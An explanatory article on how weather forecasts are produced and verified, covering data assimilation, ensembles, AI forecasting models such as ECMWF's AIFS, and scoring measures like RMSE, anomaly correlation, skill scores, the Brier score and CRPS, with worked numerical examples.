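# How Weather Forecasts Have Improved Since the 1970s, and What Small Gains at Long Lead Times Are Worth

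## How weather forecasts are made and checked

A modern weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer model applies the laws of motion and heat to that estimate, advancing in short time steps until it reaches the forecast day. Meteorologists call this numerical weather prediction. Large forecasting centres do it for the whole globe several times a day, and every day they compare their earlier forecasts with the weather that followed. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet counted this daily test as an advantage over many other sciences. It also allowed them to measure progress, and they reported that forecast skill three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade.

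Weather forecasts improve gradually. Whether a small improvement in forecasts for a week or more ahead is worth anything depends on how forecasters measure it and who uses the forecasts.

### From observations to an analysis

Around 1900 the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating the weather as an initial value problem, in which the state of a system at one moment and the equations for how it changes are in principle enough to calculate its state at any later moment. If x is the state of the atmosphere (wind, pressure, temperature and humidity everywhere), the laws of physics give its rate of change, dx/dt = F(x). A model uses this to calculate future states in small time steps. In the simplest scheme, the state a short time Δt later is roughly x + F(x)Δt, and the model repeats the calculation from that new state.

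According to Lynch's *Weather and climate forecasting* (2010), Bjerknes divided forecasting into two steps, using observations to determine the starting state of the atmosphere and then the laws of motion to calculate how it changes. He saw no way to do this in practice. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a scheme for the second step in 1922, but it needed far more arithmetic than people could do by hand. In 1950 a team under Jule Charney ran four 24-hour forecasts for past days on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Each took about 24 hours to compute. The first real-time computer forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. By 2015, according to Bauer and colleagues, global models were solving the equations at about half a billion points per time step.

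A thundercloud can be smaller than the spacing of a global model's grid, and friction and raindrop formation occur on even smaller scales. Modellers therefore use simplified formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate the net effect of such processes on the heat, moisture and momentum of each grid box. Much of the error in forecasts of rain and cloud comes from these formulas.

Finding the atmosphere's starting state is as hard as stepping it forward in time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that has issued forecasts since 1979, receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu, English and colleagues (2026) in *From space to forecast*. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. The rest come from weather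 stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and radiosondes, which are instrument packages carried up by balloons. Satellites measure radiation, from which scientists have to infer temperature and humidity. No collection of instruments covers every point of the grid at the same moment.

Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. According to lecturers at the University of Reading (2026), it needs that forecast (which they call the background), the observations, an uncertainty for each, and a rule for converting the model's variables into the quantities that instruments measure. The system uses this rule to calculate what a satellite would have measured if the background were exactly right, and compares the result with the actual reading. It then adjusts the background to reduce the differences, giving more weight to whichever source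 is more reliable.

Suppose the background estimate of the temperature at a station is 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, and the thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weight for the thermometer is the background's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors, which is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The combined estimate is 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 °C. A real system does this for the whole globe at once, so a reading in one place also corrects the estimate in others.

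The result is the analysis, a centre's best gridded estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given time. Most global centres produce it with a method called 4D-Var. *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction* (Bonavita and Lean, 2021) describes the method as a search for one continuous model run, typically 6 to 12 hours long, that agrees as well as possible with both the background and every observation in that window. ECMWF adopted 4D-Var in 1997, Météo-France in 2000, Britain's Met Office in 2004, the Japan Meteorological Agency and Environment Canada in 2005, and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009. These and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction are most of the centres that appear in comparisons of global forecasts.

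Each analysis is the starting point for a forecast, and the first few hours of that forecast become the background for the next analysis. Every analysis is therefore partly shaped by the model, most strongly where observations are sparse.

Centres also keep improving their assimilation systems, so old analyses are a poor historical record, because a difference between 1985 and 2015 might come from the weather or from the software. A reanalysis avoids this problem by running one fixed system over decades of archived observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, which Pinnington (2026) describes as a blend of observations and physics, gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940.

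### Start time, valid time and lead time

Bauer and colleagues examined a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014. That date is the forecast's valid time, the moment it describes. Its start time, the moment of the analysis it began from, was 9 February. The lead time is the interval between the two, here six days or 144 hours.

The forecast for Europe was poor mostly because it put a wave in the high-altitude westerly winds in the wrong position. The wave was traced back to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations and where forecasts of upper-level wind were already far off after 24 hours. Rerunning the forecast with that region held close to the analysis removed about half of the error over Europe. A six-day forecast for Europe depends on measurements from the other side of the world, which is a large part of why centres run global models.

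Lead time runs from the start time, not from publication. Collecting observations and running the model take time, so users always get somewhat less notice than the lead time.

Forecasters group lead times into ranges, but the boundaries differ between organizations. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, sets the official ranges in its *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*. WMO (2023) defines the short range as 12 to 72 hours, the medium range as 72 to 240 hours (three to ten days), and the extended range as 10 to 30 days. ECMWF's *About our forecasts* lists a medium range of up to 15 days and a sub-seasonal range of up to 46. A forecast for day 12 is therefore medium-range at ECMWF but extended-range under the WMO definitions.

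Three days ahead, a centre forecasts the temperature for a particular afternoon. In the sub-seasonal range, it forecasts averages, usually over a week, as departures from normal for the time of year. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on these predictions includes a map from 26 June 2025 showing how far temperatures on 21–28 July were expected to depart from normal, at a lead time of 25 days to the start of that week.

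### Why the standard variable is 5.5 km up

Most long records of forecast accuracy are for forecasts of the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa). Air pressure comes from the weight of the air overhead and averages about 1,013 hPa at sea level, so about half of the atmosphere's mass lies below the 500 hPa level, which is about 5.5 km up. The level is higher where the air below it is warm, because warm air takes up more room, and lower where the air is cold.

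Meteorologists settled on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface for several reasons. Outside the tropics, the wind at that level blows nearly along the lines of equal height, and blows harder where the lines are closer together, so a map of this one variable shows the ridges and troughs that steer storms. The level is above most mountains and away from friction with the ground. Its height varies smoothly enough for a sparse network of balloons to map it. The ENIAC forecasts of 1950 also predicted this height, because a single-layer model could just about handle it. Habit is now a reason too. The curves that Bauer and colleagues published go back to 1981, and a centre that switched to another variable could no longer compare its new forecasts with its old ones.

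500 hPa scores measure how well a forecast predicts the flow about 5.5 km up, but people want to know the temperature two metres above the ground, the wind at about the height of a house and the amount of rain. These depend partly on the large-scale flow, but also on soil moisture, snow cover, coastlines, hills and cloud, many of which the model represents only through parameterisations. A grid with points 30 km apart may leave out a valley that fills with fog. A forecast can have every trough in the right place and still be wrong about the fog, so a better 500 hPa score is only indirect evidence of better forecasts at the ground.

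### Ensembles and AI weather models

No analysis is exactly right, and small errors in it grow as the forecast runs. Since the early 1990s, ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction have therefore run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, often with small random changes to the model's physics as well. The differences between starting states are about as large as the likely error of the analysis. Lynch reported in 2010 that ECMWF's ensemble had 51 members. If 17 of 51 members predict rain in Hamburg on Saturday, the raw estimate of the chance of rain is one in three. Centres also publish a single forecast from the unperturbed analysis. ECMWF called its own "HRES" for years and renamed it the Ensemble Control Forecast in May 2026, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*.

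AI weather models use statistical relationships learned from past data instead of physical equations. ECMWF runs one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), beside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In training, the AIFS takes in two past states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce its squared error against the analysis for that time. Later in training, the model forecasts up to 72 hours ahead by continuing from its own output (Clare, *AIFS a data driven probabilistic weather forecasting system*). ECMWF trained the first operational single-forecast version on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on its operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. That version went into service in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. Since 12 May 2026, ECMWF has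 run version 2 of both four times a day, out to 15 days, and each run takes minutes. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *ECMWF Newsletter #183* that systems of this kind beat physics-based models on several headline scores while using much less computing power.

They also note that the vast majority of these systems depend on ERA5 and the IFS analysis for both training and starting states. A model trained only on complete, gridded atmospheric states needs one to start from, but instruments provide scattered radiances and station reports. Data assimilation combines these observations with a physics-based model to produce the complete grid. So even where an AI model makes the better forecast, it usually depends on a physics-based model for its starting state.

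ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an exception that is still being tested, a prototype called AI-DOP that is trained only on observations. It builds its own starting state from the latest 30 hours of observations, which it processes in six-hour windows, without using an analysis or reanalysis. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest data arriving, but so far it uses only some of the available types of observation.

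### What forecasters check against

Meteorologists check forecasts, a process called verification, by comparing them with an estimate of the actual weather. The most convenient estimate is a centre's own later analysis for the time being forecast. It covers the whole globe on the right grid, but it shares a model with the forecast, which can make the forecast look better than it was at short lead times. Radiosondes provide measurements at height, though mostly over land. Surface stations record the weather people feel, but a thermometer measures one spot while a model value represents a whole grid box. A reanalysis such as ERA5 provides the same reference for forecasts made decades apart. According to WMO's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, people mostly ignore the errors in the checking data, "rightly or wrongly", and can safely do so as long as those errors are much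 smaller than the forecast's.

WMO prescribes a common procedure for scoring forecasts, because results could not be compared if every centre chose its own stations, regions and formulas. Under a 2012 draft of the procedure, hosted by ECMWF, centres score most variables against both the analysis and a shared list of radiosonde stations, which the organisers update every year. The measures include the average error, the root-mean-square error and the correlation between forecast and analysed departures from normal (centres need not compute the correlation against the radiosondes). The centres send their scores to a lead centre, which publishes the comparison. The World Meteorological Congress gave that role to ECMWF in 2011 for single forecasts, and the Japan Meteorological Agency does the same for ensembles. A WMO expert team did not agree a draft standard for exchanging surface weather scores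 until October 2014, when the 500 hPa record was already more than thirty years long.

### Quality and value

All of these scores measure how closely forecasts match the weather. Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, pointed out that people mean three separate things when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that someone gets by using the forecast to make a decision.

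A forecast's value doesn't always match its quality. The WMO working group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but has little value because nobody would have planned for anything else. A model may also predict isolated thunderstorms in a region but put every one in the wrong spot. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it could be very useful to a forecaster deciding whether to warn the public. At an airport, where unexpected fog is expensive, forecasters may be right to predict fog more often than it occurs and accept the false alarms, even though this gives them a worse score on measures that square the errors.

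Murphy noted that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is inherently nonlinear, and that when a measure captures only one aspect of quality, a better forecast by that measure can even be worth less. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, a study of temperature forecasts, assumes that improvements of a few degrees are unimportant to many users in most cases. But for a fruit grower deciding whether to light the orchard heaters, a single degree either side of freezing can decide the crop. A forecast whose average error over the year has fallen by 2% may still be no better on the few nights when frost is possible.

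## Error, correlation and skill at each lead time

Murphy also divided quality into nine attributes, and most records of forecast improvement are based on four of them. The WMO working group defines bias as how closely the average forecast agrees with the average observation, and accuracy as how closely individual forecasts agree with the outcomes. It defines association as the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations, and skill as accuracy relative to that of another forecast. A new model can improve on one of these without improving on the others. Even when it improves on all four, the percentage gain depends heavily on which one a centre reports.

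### Bias and root-mean-square error

Call the forecast f and the outcome o. For a set of forecasts with the same lead time,

bias = average of (f − o)

RMSE = √[average of (f − o)²]

Suppose a model's temperature forecasts for four nights are 1, 1, 1 and 5 °C too warm. Its bias is +2 °C and its mean absolute error is 2 °C, but its root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √(28/4), or about 2.6 °C. If every forecast had been 2 °C too warm, the bias would have been the same but the RMSE would have been 2 °C. The RMSE differs because squaring gives large errors extra weight. In *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology*, Stanski, Wilson and Burrows (1989) considered such measures most useful where large errors are relatively more serious than small ones.

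Errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the RMSE. The mean squared error (MSE), which is the RMSE before taking the square root, splits exactly into two parts:

MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

If a model runs 2 °C too warm on average and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 °C, its RMSE is √(4 + 9), or 3.6 °C. Subtracting 2 °C from every forecast lowers the RMSE to 3 °C without any change to the model. Real biases are harder to remove because they vary. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, mapped the errors in ECMWF's night-time temperature forecasts five days ahead and found that bias made up a substantial part of the RMSE in some areas and depended strongly on the season. If forecasts for a place are 2 °C too warm in winter and 2 °C too cold in summer, the annual bias is zero, but both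 errors still contribute to the RMSE.

RMSE is conveniently measured in metres or degrees, but it depends on how variable the weather is. For 2025, Haiden gives a day-5 temperature RMSE of 2.74 °C for the US Midwest and 4.74 °C for Siberia, which is about 70% larger. Siberian temperatures are harder to forecast to within a given number of degrees because they depart further from normal, but only about 20% further. Dividing each RMSE by the typical size of the local departures gives 0.47 for the Midwest and 0.67 for Siberia, so the Siberian forecasts are worse even after accounting for the more variable weather.

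The measured error also depends on where a centre checks its forecasts. In the year to August 2001, the Met Office's five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height for the southern hemisphere had an RMSE of 72 m against its own analyses. Against radiosondes, the RMSE was 53 m for forecasts started at midnight and 57 m for those started at noon. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) explains that the radiosonde figures are lower because most radiosonde stations are away from the Southern Ocean, where the height varies most.

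### Anomaly correlation

The 500 hPa surface is always high over the tropics and low over the poles, and always lower in winter than in summer. Almost any forecast would get that much right, so its raw correlation with the outcome would be high. ECMWF (2015) therefore advises users to subtract the climatological average from both forecast and outcome first. The departures that remain are called anomalies. With f′ for the forecast anomaly and o′ for the observed one, the anomaly correlation is

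AC = sum of (f′ × o′) / √[sum of f′² × sum of o′²]

where the sums run over the grid points of a region, weighted by area. In the WMO version, centres also subtract the region's average anomaly from each field, which removes the effect of a uniform shift.

A forecast can have an AC of 1 if it gets the pattern right but the size wrong. If the surface turns out to be 120 m above normal at one point and 60 m below normal at two others, a forecast of +60, −30 and −30 m has an AC of exactly 1, although it is 60 m off at the first point and has an RMSE of 42 m. This property also makes the AC convenient for comparing regions where the height varies by different amounts. Simmons and Hollingsworth used it to compare the two hemispheres, which they could not do with RMSE.

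### Skill scores and the forecasts they refer to

A skill score compares the error E of a forecast with the error E_ref of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − E/E_ref

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Stanski and colleagues list three usual references, in increasing order of sophistication: chance, persistence and climatology. A chance forecast is a pure guess. A persistence forecast says that present conditions will continue, so it requires only today's weather. A climatology forecast gives the long-term average, which requires a historical record.

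Old figures for the global model of the US National Meteorological Center show how much the choice matters. Hirano (1991), in *Medium Range Forecast Model 500mb Forecast Skill Levels*, tabulated the RMSE of the model and of persistence, both divided by the RMSE of a climatology forecast. For the northern hemisphere in the winter of 1987–88, his numbers lead to these skill scores:

| Lead time | Model error / climatology error | Persistence error / climatology error | Skill against climatology | Skill against persistence |
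|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.17 | 0.66 | 83% | 74% |
| 3 days | 0.45 | 1.06 | 55% | 58% |
| 5 days | 0.73 | 1.20 | 27% | 39% |
| 7 days | 0.94 | 1.26 | 6% | 25% |
| 8 days | 1.03 | 1.29 | −3% | 20% |
| 10 days | 1.14 | 1.34 | −14% | 15% |

Persistence is harder to beat than the long-term average for the first day or two, because the weather has had little time to change. From day 3 on, the long-term average is the better guess. At day 10 the model still has a skill of 15% against persistence, but its error is larger than that of the long-term average.

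Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, considered a mixture of climatology and persistence, which is harder to beat than either alone. If today's anomalies have a correlation of r with those some days later, the best mixture is today's anomaly multiplied by r. Its RMSE is √(1 − r²) times that of climatology. Hirano's value of r for two days is 0.56, so the mixture's RMSE is 0.83 times that of climatology, compared with 0.94 times for persistence.

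Centres use different conventions for skill scores. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) uses RMSE for single forecasts of the upper air, with persistence as the reference. A chart in ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* uses ERA5 as the reference instead. Many academic papers use squared error, with climatology as the reference. Using the MSE for E instead of the RMSE, with the same reference, raises the model's day 5 skill in the table from 27% to 47%.

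### The S1 score

The longest US record uses another measure, the S1 score, which dates from 1947 and originally served to evaluate the National Meteorological Center's human forecasters. It measures errors in gradients, the differences in pressure or height between neighbouring points, which largely determine the wind. Hirano, in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*, gives the formula as

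S1 = 100 × (sum of the absolute errors in the gradients) / (sum of the gradients, taking the forecast or the observed one, whichever is larger)

If the pressure differs by 8 hPa between two points and the forecast difference is 6 hPa, the error is 2 hPa. Dividing that by the larger difference, 8 hPa, and multiplying by 100 gives an S1 of 25 for this pair alone. Lower scores are better. A forecast that is 5 hPa too high everywhere gets a perfect score of 0, because all the differences between points are right. A forecast with the same pressure everywhere gets 100.

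Because of its denominator, the S1 score penalizes a gradient that is too weak more than one that is too strong by the same amount. If the true difference is 8 hPa, a forecast of 12 hPa scores 33 (100 × 4/12), while a forecast of 4 hPa scores 50 (100 × 4/8). The score therefore encourages forecasters to draw gradients too strong rather than too weak, whereas RMSE encourages an uncertain forecaster to stay close to normal.

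Hirano also converted S1 into a skill score, using the average S1 of the manual forecasts made up to June 1966 as the reference. On this scale, the 1993 forecasts of sea-level pressure, with an S1 of 34.4, have a skill of about 46%. A fixed reference is useful for tracking progress because it never gets harder to beat, but it is little help in comparing the forecasts with climatology. The score also understates the improvement, because the computer forecasts had a lead time of 36 hours and the manual forecasts only 30.

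### The link between error and correlation

RMSE and AC look like separate measures, but for a realistic forecast each nearly determines the other. Subtracting the same climatological value from forecast and outcome leaves the difference between them unchanged, so f − o = f′ − o′. Let s be the standard deviation of the observed anomalies and s_f that of the forecast ones. Squaring the difference and averaging gives, for an unbiased forecast,

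MSE = s_f² + s² − 2 × s_f × s × AC

A good physics-based model produces ridges and troughs about as strong as real ones at every lead time. In that case s_f = s, and the formula shrinks to

MSE = 2s²(1 − AC)

For 500 hPa height outside the tropics, s is typically around 100 m. The table gives the resulting RMSE, the squared-error skill against climatology (2 × AC − 1), and the square of the AC.

| AC | RMSE | Skill against climatology | AC² |
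|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20 m | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 63 m | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 89 m | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 100 m | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 141 m | −1 | 0 |

A climatology forecast, which always predicts the long-term average, has an error of s, here 100 m. A realistic model's error reaches s when its AC falls to 0.5, so the model is then no more accurate than climatology. When no correlation is left, the model's error levels off at √2 times s, or 41% larger than climatology's.

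In Hirano's 1991 tables for the winter of 1987–88, the persistence forecasts fit the short formula to within about 0.01 at every lead time from one to ten days. This is expected, because a persistence forecast is a real state of the atmosphere and so has anomalies of the right size. For the model, the formula gives errors 2 to 5% too large from day 2 on, as expected if the model's anomalies were slightly too weak. At short lead times, rounding the AC to two decimals can hide a large difference in error. For day 1, Hirano lists an AC of 0.99, which could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, and over that range the RMSE falls from 17% of s to 10%.

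The temperature forecasts that Haiden examined fit too. An AC of 0.88 in the US Midwest implies an RMSE of 0.49 times the standard deviation, and Haiden reports 0.47. For Siberia, an AC of 0.76 implies 0.69, and Haiden reports 0.67. Both estimates are a little high because the forecast anomalies were weaker than the real ones, at 5.72 against 5.89 °C in the Midwest and 6.55 against 7.07 °C in Siberia. With these values, the longer formula gives 4.74 °C for Siberia, which matches the reported RMSE. For the Midwest it gives 2.85 °C instead of the reported 2.74 °C, and rounding in the AC could account for about half of that gap.

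The formula also shows why RMSE and AC can differ on which days were forecast well. Suppose the RMSE is 50 m on two days. On the first, the westerlies blow almost straight and the anomalies are only about 60 m, so the AC is 0.65. On the second, a stationary high blocks the westerlies and the anomalies reach 150 m, so the AC is 0.94. In practice, according to ECMWF (2015), blocked flow tends to raise both the RMSE and the AC, so the same forecast can look bad by RMSE and good by AC.

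### Potential and actual skill

The last column of the table, AC², comes from Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*. They split the skill against climatology into separate terms. Leaving out a correction for periods whose average weather differs from the long-term climatology, the result is

skill = AC² − (AC − s_f/s)² − (bias/s)²

The last term is the penalty for ordinary bias, which Murphy and Epstein call unconditional. The middle term is the penalty for conditional bias, an error that depends on the forecast value. If the AC is 0.6 and the forecast anomalies are as large as real ones, a forecast of 200 m above normal is followed, on average, by only 120 m above normal. *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter of the survey by Stanski and colleagues, shows this effect growing with lead time in plots of Canadian marine wind forecasts.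 The correlation drops from 0.79 at the start of the forecast to 0.60 after 36 hours, and the line that best predicts the observed wind from the forecast wind becomes flatter. If the line were horizontal, the forecast would be no better than the average at predicting the wind.

Multiplying each forecast anomaly by 0.6 would remove this conditional bias and raise the skill from 0.20 to 0.36. Murphy and Epstein therefore call AC² potential skill, the skill a forecast could have without its biases. In a small sample of US forecasts, they found that actual skill fell considerably below potential skill after about four days, mainly because of conditional bias. For a forecast with anomalies of realistic size, the gap is (1 − AC)², which is 0.04 at an AC of 0.8 and 0.16 at 0.6. They regard this gap as the skill lost by keeping highs and lows on the map that the model can no longer predict.

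This penalty complicates comparisons between models, because a model with weaker anomalies can have a lower RMSE without predicting the positions of highs and lows any better. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the second version of the AIFS lists the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies next to the AC and the RMSE, so readers can see whether the new version's forecasts have become more or less active.

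### Where 0.6 and 0.8 come from

In their 2015 review, Bauer and colleagues treated a forecast as useful if its AC was above 0.6 and as highly accurate if it was above 0.8. The 0.6 threshold goes back to work at ECMWF in the late 1970s. Earlier studies had put the limit of prediction at the point where two forecasts from slightly different starting states differ as much as two random states of the atmosphere. Bengtsson (1981), in *Numerical prediction of atmospheric blocking*, thought this definition had little practical meaning. He preferred "useful predictability", which lasts until the forecast error is as large as that of climatology. In 1979, Anthony Hollingsworth and colleagues had applied this limit to a series of ten-day forecasts. Bengtsson reported that it agreed "quite well" with a separate subjective evaluation and corresponded to an AC of around 0.6.

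The evidence for 0.6 was thin. Bengtsson shows seven forecasts from that work, all from February 1976, and their useful range varied from less than five days to more than eight. The number is also puzzling, since a realistic, unbiased forecast reaches climatology's error at an AC of 0.5. The models of the time may explain the difference. If a model's anomalies are 20% too strong, its error reaches climatology's at an AC of exactly 0.6, and bias also raises the crossing point. Bengtsson remarked that all the numerical models he knew of produced systematic errors. By the winter of 1987–88, the crossing in Hirano's tables was at about 0.46. The definition that produced 0.6 would therefore give a lower number now, and the remaining support for 0.6 is the judgement of the people who looked at the maps.

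ECMWF (2015) presents the threshold as an empirical finding about the largest weather patterns. Hirano called 0.6 the lower limit for "synoptically useful" forecasts, meaning useful for placing highs and lows on the map, but he had doubts about it. The US model reached that limit at 7.2 days in the winter of 1989–90, and he wrote that a seven-day forecast "may be somewhat useful, but probably not at a 60% level of perfection." He also considered a stricter standard, a potential skill (AC²) of 0.5, or an AC of 0.71, which the forecasts met for a little under six days.

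Forecasters still use an anomaly correlation (AC) of 0.6 as the threshold. ECMWF's current user guide says the AC falls to 0.6 at day 8 or 9 for its single control forecast and at about day 10 for the ensemble mean, the average of all the forecasts in the ensemble. Mass (2026), in *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?*, gives 8 days for the main US model, 10 for the US ensemble mean and 11 for the European one, and finds that machine learning adds another day. The figures for single forecasts and ensemble means are not strictly comparable, because averaging smooths away features that the members disagree about, which removes conditional bias. At an AC of 0.6, a forecast with no conditional or unconditional bias has an RMSE of 0.8 times s, while a single realistic forecast has an RMSE of 0.89 times s.

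The 0.8 threshold is even more arbitrary. Haiden and colleagues use it for one of ECMWF's headline scores, the lead time at which the AC of 500 hPa height forecasts drops below 80%. But ECMWF (2015) describes forecasts at 0.8 only as having "still some skill in large-scale synoptic patterns". A realistic forecast at that level has an RMSE 37% below climatology's, compared with 11% at 0.6. Both are reasonable thresholds, but nothing in the formulas singles out 0.8, and 0.75 or 0.85 would also be reasonable.

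An arbitrary threshold does little harm if everyone uses the same one, but the measured amount of progress can still depend on the choice. According to Hirano, the lead time at which AC fell to 0.6 increased by 1.4 days between 1982 and 1990 for the US model's summer forecasts of the northern hemisphere. For the same forecasts, the lead time at which RMSE reached that of climatology increased by 2.8 days. The winter gains were 1.7 days by AC and 2.3 days by RMSE. RMSE includes bias and anomalies of the wrong size, so model changes that reduced those errors would have improved RMSE but barely affected AC.

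### One improvement, several percentages

The same improvement in forecasts can look small or large depending on the measure. In a realistic example, the AC of a 500 hPa forecast for a day or two ahead rises from 0.98 to 0.985, an increase of 0.5%. 1 − AC falls from 0.02 to 0.015, so the squared error falls by 25% and the RMSE falls by 13%, from 20 to about 17 m.

The same step of 0.005 in AC means something else at longer lead times:

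| Change in AC | Rise in correlation | Rise in skill against climatology | Cut in squared error | Cut in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.985 | 0.5% | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.80 to 0.805 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.60 to 0.605 | 0.8% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

An improvement in short-range forecasts looks largest as a percentage change in squared error. At lead times where the correlation is near the 0.6 threshold, it looks largest as a percentage change in the skill score, because skill there is close to zero and even a small gain is a large fraction of it. If persistence is the reference, skill at that range is higher, so the same gain is a smaller percentage.

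Reports of progress often give a percentage without naming the score. In ECMWF's summary of its 2025 evaluation, for instance, the AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS in the medium range. Haiden reports a 10% lower RMSE for temperature at the 850 hPa level (about 1.5 km up) at day 5. That is a 19% reduction in squared error. For a forecast with realistic anomalies and an AC of 0.8, it would also raise the AC by just under 5%, to 0.84. By contrast, a 5% gain in skill for a forecast near the 0.6 threshold, as in the bottom row of the table, lowers an RMSE of 89 m by about half a metre.

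## Scoring forecasts given as probabilities

ECMWF's single forecast map for day 10 looks as definite as the one for tomorrow. It might show a storm centred over Ireland, even though the anomaly correlation (AC) at that lead time is below 0.6 and the storm could easily end up over Norway or never form. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026), an article about a shared archive of ensemble forecasts, explains that centres run ensembles to show such alternatives. If 15 of an ensemble's 51 members have the storm over Ireland, 12 have it over Norway and 24 have no storm, people in Ireland can plan for a chance of about 30% instead of expecting the storm on the single map.

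Probability forecasts are harder to score than forecasts of a single value, because judging them takes many forecasts. Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification I*, asked students on an ECMWF course whether a 10% chance of rain was a good forecast if it then rained. Nobody can tell from that day alone, because it should rain on one in ten days with that forecast.

### Reliability, resolution and sharpness

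Forecasts are reliable if events happen as often as the probabilities imply, so that rain follows 30% of the forecasts that gave it a 30% chance. They have resolution if rain is more common than usual after some forecasts and less common than usual after others. They are sharp if the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so someone who knows nothing about the weather can make sharp forecasts.

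The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

BS = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Leutbecher splits the score into three parts, after grouping the days by the probability forecast for them:

BS = REL − RES + UNC

REL = average of (frequency of the event in the group − p)²

RES = average of (frequency in the group − overall frequency)²

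UNC = overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency)

REL is 0 for perfectly reliable forecasts and larger for less reliable ones. RES measures resolution, and higher values are better. UNC depends only on the weather.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. Half of the days are settled, with rain on 10% of them, and half are unsettled, with rain on 50%. Four forecasters give these probabilities:

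| Forecaster | Settled days | Unsettled days | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Careful | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 0% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Reversed | 50% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The climatology forecaster always gives the long-term chance of rain. These forecasts are perfectly reliable as long as the climate is stable, but they have no resolution and would not help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The overconfident forecaster gives the sharpest forecasts but scores worse than the climatology forecaster. The reversed forecaster scores worst, but has as much resolution as the careful one. The WMO working group's *Forecast verification* explains that forecasts can have resolution even when they are wrong, as long as they separate one type of outcome from another. Anyone with a record of the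 reversed forecasts could swap the two numbers and match the careful forecaster, but no correction could do that for the climatology forecasts because they are the same every day.

Real ensembles need corrections too. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* describes a three-month sample in which it rained about 20% of the time when the ensemble gave a 20% chance of rain six days ahead. But when the ensemble gave a 90% chance of more than 1 mm, that much fell only 60% of the time.

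Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested how much such corrections can change a comparison, using ECMWF's wind forecasts for more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025. The uncorrected IFS ensemble was substantially better than the uncorrected AIFS ensemble at every lead time. Correcting both statistically made the gap much smaller, and the remaining difference was mostly significant only at short lead times. Much of the original difference therefore came from errors that a user with past data could remove.

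### The continuous ranked probability score

The Brier score requires a yes-or-no event, such as more than 1 mm of rain. For temperature or wind speed, forecasters usually want to score the whole distribution, and the most common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble, ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* (2025) gives it as

CRPS = (average distance from members to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

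The second average covers every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself. Suppose three members predict 1, 3 and 5 mm of rain, and 4 mm falls. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, and their average is 1.67. The nine distances between members add up to 16, so half their average is 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 mm. A single forecast of 3 mm would have an error of 1 mm. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) notes that the CRPS has the same unit as the observation and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value, so the two numbers can be compared.

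The single forecast will sometimes score better than the ensemble. If 3 mm had fallen, its error would have been 0 and the ensemble's CRPS 0.44. But if 1, 3 and 5 mm are in fact equally likely, the ensemble scores better on average, with 0.89 against 1.33 for the single forecast.

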